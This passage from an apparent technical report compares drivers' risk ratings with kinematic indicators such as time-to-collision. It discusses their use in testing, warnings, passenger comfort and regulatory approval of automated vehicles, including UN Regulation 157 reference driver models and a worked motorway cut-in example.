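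Ratings mislead most when a road looks simple and the danger comes from something drivers don't expect. The clearest example on Watts and Quimby's route was a rural crossroads with traffic lights. It had five injury accidents and the second-highest accident rate, but drivers ranked it exactly in the middle for danger. The approaches were straight and fast, and unbroken lines of trees made the other road hard to notice. The drivers had instructions to turn right there, so they may also have given little thought to the risk of going straight through a red light.

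A straight dual carriageway with a view of 1,200 m was among the five places drivers considered safest, although two accidents had occurred there. A gap in the central strip let cars cross to a picnic area. Until a car pulled out, TTC would not have revealed this danger either. A road inspection could have found the gap before any accident.

Drivers can also misjudge what they can see. At one rural hill crest, they could on average have stopped 39 m short of an object about a metre high. For an object 15 cm high, such as a fallen branch, they would have needed another 14 m to stop in time. They ranked the crest among the safest third of places, perhaps because they were looking for cars.

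Memorable accidents may push ratings too high. Drivers ranked a level crossing sixth for danger although it had no reported injury accident in four years. Watts and Quimby suggest that the drivers remembered the publicity about crashes when automatic barriers were new. That may be right, but collisions with trains are rare and often fatal, so four years without a reported injury accident at one crossing is too little evidence to conclude that the drivers overrated the danger.

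## Using ratings and indicators in safety assessment

Developers of automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems can use risk ratings and kinematic indicators for four jobs, each of which needs something different.

| Job | What the measure must do |
|---|---|
| Choosing test scenarios | Find varied situations in which the system might fail |
| Triggering warnings | Give a result early enough to act on, with few false alarms |
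| Tuning a vehicle's driving style | Predict how safe passengers feel throughout a ride |
| Deciding on release | Estimate how much harm the system would cause, compared with a benchmark |

### Choosing test scenarios

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so developers need a quick way to find the parts worth testing. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, combine the driver's risk field with the physics of a possible crash:

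Risk = driver's risk field × cost, summed over the surrounding vehicles

Xiong and colleagues limit the field's peak and change how it lengthens with speed. Each surrounding vehicle has a cost:

Cost = base + a × ln(1 + ½ × mass × its speed²) + b × ln(1 + ¼ × mass × relative speed²)

The base is a constant, and a and b are weights. The logarithms make the cost fairly insensitive to severity. For a mass of 1,500 kg, doubling the relative speed from 15 to 30 m/s quadruples the energy but raises the last logarithm only from 11.3 to 12.7.

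A neural network learns to predict this risk from the first part of a recording, which makes it fast enough to rank large collections of recordings. Xiong and colleagues trained it on INTERACTION, a dataset of over a million vehicle and pedestrian tracks from merges, junctions and roundabouts. They tested it on FLUID, a dataset from busy urban intersections with traffic lights.

They also compared their risk score with the inverse of TTC. The median inverse TTC was 0, and they report that over half the scenarios had no direct risk by that measure. The median of their own score was 7.41, which they take as a sign that it captures hazards TTC misses. But the higher median is not evidence of better detection, because the score includes a base cost to keep it above zero, even for stationary vehicles. Adding 7.41 to every inverse TTC would produce the same median without changing the order of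 any two scenarios.

FLUID's risk labels allow a better test. An AUC of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Measure | AUC | Risky samples in its top 100 | Risky samples in its top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused score | 0.792 | 95 | 799 |
| Potential Damage Risk | 0.726 | 89 | 768 |
| Inverse headway | 0.676 | 98 | 732 |
| Inverse post-encroachment time | 0.501 | 67 | 584 |
| Required deceleration | 0.493 | 72 | 593 |

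The fused score was the best overall, although plain headway did slightly better in the top 100. This test did not include TTC, so the only evidence that the new score beats it is the medians and a few examples.

Post-encroachment time did no better than chance overall, and 58 per cent of its top 1,000 samples were risky. So probably about six in ten of all samples were labelled risky, which makes 799 out of 1,000 less impressive. The share of risky samples would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where dangerous moments are rare. Xiong and colleagues also don't explain how FLUID's samples were labelled. If the labels came from a kinematic rule, a measure could do well just by resembling that rule.

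The "perceived" part of the score has no direct support either, because Xiong and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings. Kolekar and colleagues did compare the original field with drivers' comments on a test track, but the new version has a different height, length and cost, so their result may not apply to it. Having people rate a few hundred of the scenarios, including many with an infinite TTC, would directly test whether the fused score predicts their ratings better than headway does.

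Even a perfect ranking wouldn't give a crash rate, which also depends on how common each type of scenario is:

Expected crashes per km = sum of (encounters per km × chance of a crash in each encounter)

Suppose an automated car meets an alarming kind of cut-in once every 100,000 km and crashes in 1 per cent of these encounters. It also passes an unremarkable kind of junction once every kilometre and crashes once in two million passes. With these invented figures, the cut-ins cause 0.1 crashes per million kilometres and the junctions cause 0.5. Someone who used ratings in place of crash risk would work on the cut-ins and neglect the junctions, which cause five times as many crashes.

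Test scenarios can also be too easy. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, describes simulations of two automatic emergency braking systems in rear-end crashes. Some crashes were reconstructed from real ones in a German database. The researchers created others from recordings of ordinary driving and near-crashes by making the following driver fail to respond. The crashes based on near-crashes were about as critical as the real ones but less severe, and those based on ordinary driving were less critical and less severe. Both braking systems avoided more of the artificial crashes than the real ones, so a developer who used only artificial crashes would overestimate the systems' benefit.

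### Triggering warnings

A warning must come while the driver can still respond, so it can't rely on post-encroachment time, which is known only after the encounter. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews indicators of this kind and concludes that no single one is valid for every type of conflict.

TTC is available in time, but the right moment to warn depends on the closing speed. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed:

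TTC needed = reaction time + closing speed ÷ (2 × braking)

A driver who reacts in 1.85 seconds, the time Watts and Quimby measured, and brakes at 4 m/s² needs a warning at a TTC of 3.1 seconds when closing at 10 m/s and 5.6 seconds when closing at 30 m/s. A fixed threshold of 4 seconds would be earlier than necessary at the lower speed and too late at the higher one.

False alarms are a safety problem because annoyed drivers may ignore the warnings or turn them off. Olleja notes that annoyance matters less for the safety of an automated vehicle, which keeps driving regardless of how its passengers feel. Ratings can help developers of warning systems learn which alarms drivers consider justified. But a system that warned only when drivers already felt at risk would add little, because many would already be braking.

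Warnings may be more useful where drivers respond too little to a risk. Olleja describes an analysis of over 6,000 hours of driving that combined drivers' glances away from the road with simulated crashes. Drivers looked away for slightly less time when they followed closely. At a headway of 0.7 seconds, this reduced the modelled crash risk by about 25 per cent, but the risk was still much higher than at longer headways. But drivers began far fewer glances away when they were closing quickly on the car ahead.

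Kondoh's participants reported much more risk at short headways, so drivers may feel this risk but not adjust their glances enough. The two studies involved different people, so this is only a possible explanation. Still, a system that warns drivers about long glances could reasonably warn them sooner when the car is following closely.

### Tuning driving style for passengers

Ratings are the more direct measure when the aim is for passengers to feel safe. TTC can understate or overstate risk. For example, it would indicate no problem with Car A's half-second headway.

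TTC can also be very short during a comfortable stop. If a car brakes at a constant rate and stops behind a stationary queue, its TTC reaches a minimum shortly before it stops:

Lowest TTC = √(2 × final gap ÷ braking)

A car that brakes gently at 2 m/s² and stops 2 m behind the queue reaches a TTC of 1.4 seconds. This is below the Swedish threshold of 1.5 seconds for a serious conflict, although most passengers would probably notice nothing unusual. To keep the TTC above 4 seconds while braking at the same rate, the car would have to stop 16 m behind the queue.

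Developers need ratings from people riding as passengers. They also need ratings of whole rides as well as of the worst moments, because rides with similar peaks can have very different averages. One setting is unlikely to suit everyone, since the drivers Kondoh observed chose quite different headways.

Developers should use ratings only to choose between driving styles that are already safe enough. Passengers may not object when a car drives too fast past roadside poles, since the New Zealand drivers underrated that hazard. They may also dislike sensible braking for a hazard they can't see, and a developer who aimed only for low risk ratings could remove that braking.

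### What the rules ask for

The decision to release a system depends on how much harm it would do. Measuring that through road testing alone takes a long time. If human drivers have 1.3 crashes per million kilometres, an automated fleet would need to drive about 2.3 million kilometres without a crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its crash rate is no higher. Deaths and serious injuries are rarer than crashes, so comparing those would take much longer.

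According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. They include UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force. A six-month period for objections began on 30 July with a notice from the United Nations (2026).

A central requirement of the draft global regulation on automated driving systems is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, also lists audits, in-service monitoring and general duties, such as not causing a collision. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) adds that the system must perform at least as well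 as "a competent and careful human driver".

None of the duties Sidley describes concerns how safe passengers feel. Sidley also reports that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements, so it would not have included a minimum passenger rating. The European Union requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users. Evidence that passengers felt safe would not be enough to meet this requirement, because it concerns risk.

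Ratings could still support parts of a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, draft guidance from spring 2026 states that test participants should represent the system's expected users and not only engineers. It also encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants. The same principles would make passenger ratings more useful.

Other guidance concerns unreasonable disruption to traffic. Under a British proposal, an automated vehicle may wait at a turn or slow down for traffic lights even if others must adjust their speed. Ratings from those road users could help show whether a vehicle seems careful or obstructive. Olleja distinguishes safety from "drivership", Fraade-Blanar and colleagues' term for driving that meets society's expectations.

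### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

A benchmark such as "competent and careful" is useful only if engineers can work out what such a driver would do. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, includes two mathematical models for this purpose. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models identify the collisions an automated vehicle should be able to prevent.

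Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of everyday driving. In each one, another vehicle had cut in front of a driver, who braked and avoided a collision. The researchers reconstructed each event and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

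| | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers braking | The other car moves over 0.375 m from its lane centre, and TTC is below 2 s | The cars' predicted paths suggest a collision |
| Strongest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Median start of braking | 0.5 s later than the driver | 0.7 s earlier than the driver |
| Events with no response | 4 | 0 |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

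The first model waits 1.15 seconds after the other car leaves its normal position, however fast that car is moving sideways. All three of its crashes involved fairly quick lane changes. The second model sometimes responded to small movements long before a lane change, and once braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

Olleja and colleagues conclude that neither model behaves like the driver it is meant to represent. A model that brakes too late may lead regulators to accept collisions that a careful driver would have avoided, and one that brakes too early may lead them to expect an automated vehicle to prevent collisions that no reasonable driver could.

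The evidence on timing is fairly strong, but the comparison of crashes is biased in the drivers' favour because the researchers studied only near-crashes, which excludes any driver who crashed. Some equally careful drivers might have crashed in similar situations. The researchers also treated a driver's response as starting at the first deceleration of 0.2 m/s², which easing off the accelerator could produce. This may account for part of the first model's half-second delay.

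Olleja and colleagues suggest basing future models partly on drivers' comfort limits, measured in experiments. Ratings could then help determine when a reference driver starts to respond, but not how many crashes are acceptable. They also mention that Waymo, which develops automated vehicles, has presented its own reference model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict.

### Judging a manoeuvre by its outcome

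Hindsight can also distort people's judgements of an evasive manoeuvre. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, criticise earlier researchers for calling it irrational to steer in the direction the other vehicle was moving. In many of the simulated scenarios, that vehicle carried on across the driver's path, so steering the other way worked better, but the drivers couldn't have known this when they had to choose.

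In one experiment by Li, Rakotonirainy and Yan, an oncoming car crossed into the participant's lane and kept going. A third of the participants braked and steered towards the space the car was leaving, and all of them avoided a collision. The 16 per cent who braked and steered away from the car typically hit it. If its driver had returned to the correct lane, steering away could have been the better choice.

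Johnson and colleagues exposed each participant to only one of three versions of an encounter with an oncoming car in a driving simulator. Participants reliably avoided a collision when a fairly certain escape path was available. When the oncoming car's path was very uncertain, they were less decisive and usually crashed. A collision therefore doesn't prove that the driver, whether human or automated, chose badly.

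Reviewers could reduce hindsight bias by judging a recording that stops when the vehicle begins to respond, much as Vasileva's raters judged clips without knowing how they ended. Developers could then simulate several plausible continuations and count how often the chosen manoeuvre works, which would assess the decision against more than the outcome that happened.

### Assessing one cut-in

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway. A car in the next lane, travelling at 22 m/s, indicates for one second and then moves over at 1 m/s. It is 24 m ahead when it begins to move over. Both cars are 1.8 m wide and start in the centre of lanes 3.5 m wide. One second after the other car begins to move over, the automated car brakes at 4 m/s² until their speeds match.

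When the braking starts, the gap has shrunk to 16 m. If neither car changed speed or direction, they would start to overlap sideways after 0.7 seconds and collide after 2 seconds. Recording each kind of evidence separately makes it easier to see what is known about the encounter. The passenger ratings are invented, but the other results follow from the figures above.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
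| Kinematic indicators | TTC of 2.0 s and required deceleration of 2.0 m/s² when braking begins; smallest gap 8 m |
| Likely harm | If neither car braked, a Delta-V of 4 m/s for each, assuming equal masses |
| Context | The other driver indicated; a motorcycle is 12 m behind the automated car, also at 30 m/s |
| Ratings | 40 passengers give the worst moment an average of 6.1 out of 10 (95 per cent interval 5.5 to 6.7) |

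Judging by the indicators, the automated car handled the vehicle ahead well, braking twice as hard as necessary and keeping a gap of 8 m. But the motorcycle behind it was in more danger. The automated car slowed by 8 m/s, so a rider who brakes equally hard has 12 m ÷ 8 m/s = 1.5 seconds to react. A rider who takes 1.85 seconds would hit the car at a relative speed of about 5 m/s. The Delta-V of that impact would understate the possible harm, because the rider could fall onto the road at about 27 m/s.

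The assessment should also test small changes to the encounter. If the other car had been only 15 m ahead when it began to move over, the automated car would have hit it at about 3 m/s. The competent and careful driver model would have hit it too, so the regulation's benchmark would suggest that the collision was unpreventable. But a driver who braked as hard as the model and started half a second earlier would have stopped closing the gap with about 0.3 m left.

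The average rating of 6.1 gives the developer a reason to look at how the ride felt, but it doesn't measure the probability of a crash, and passengers facing forwards may not have known about the motorcycle. Once the two cars' speeds match, the automated car is 8 m behind the other at 22 m/s, a headway of less than 0.4 seconds. If it stays there, passengers may continue to feel unsafe even though the TTC is infinite. The developer should therefore also collect ratings for the seconds after the cut-in and test whether dropping back sooner lowers them without leaving the motorcyclist even less room.
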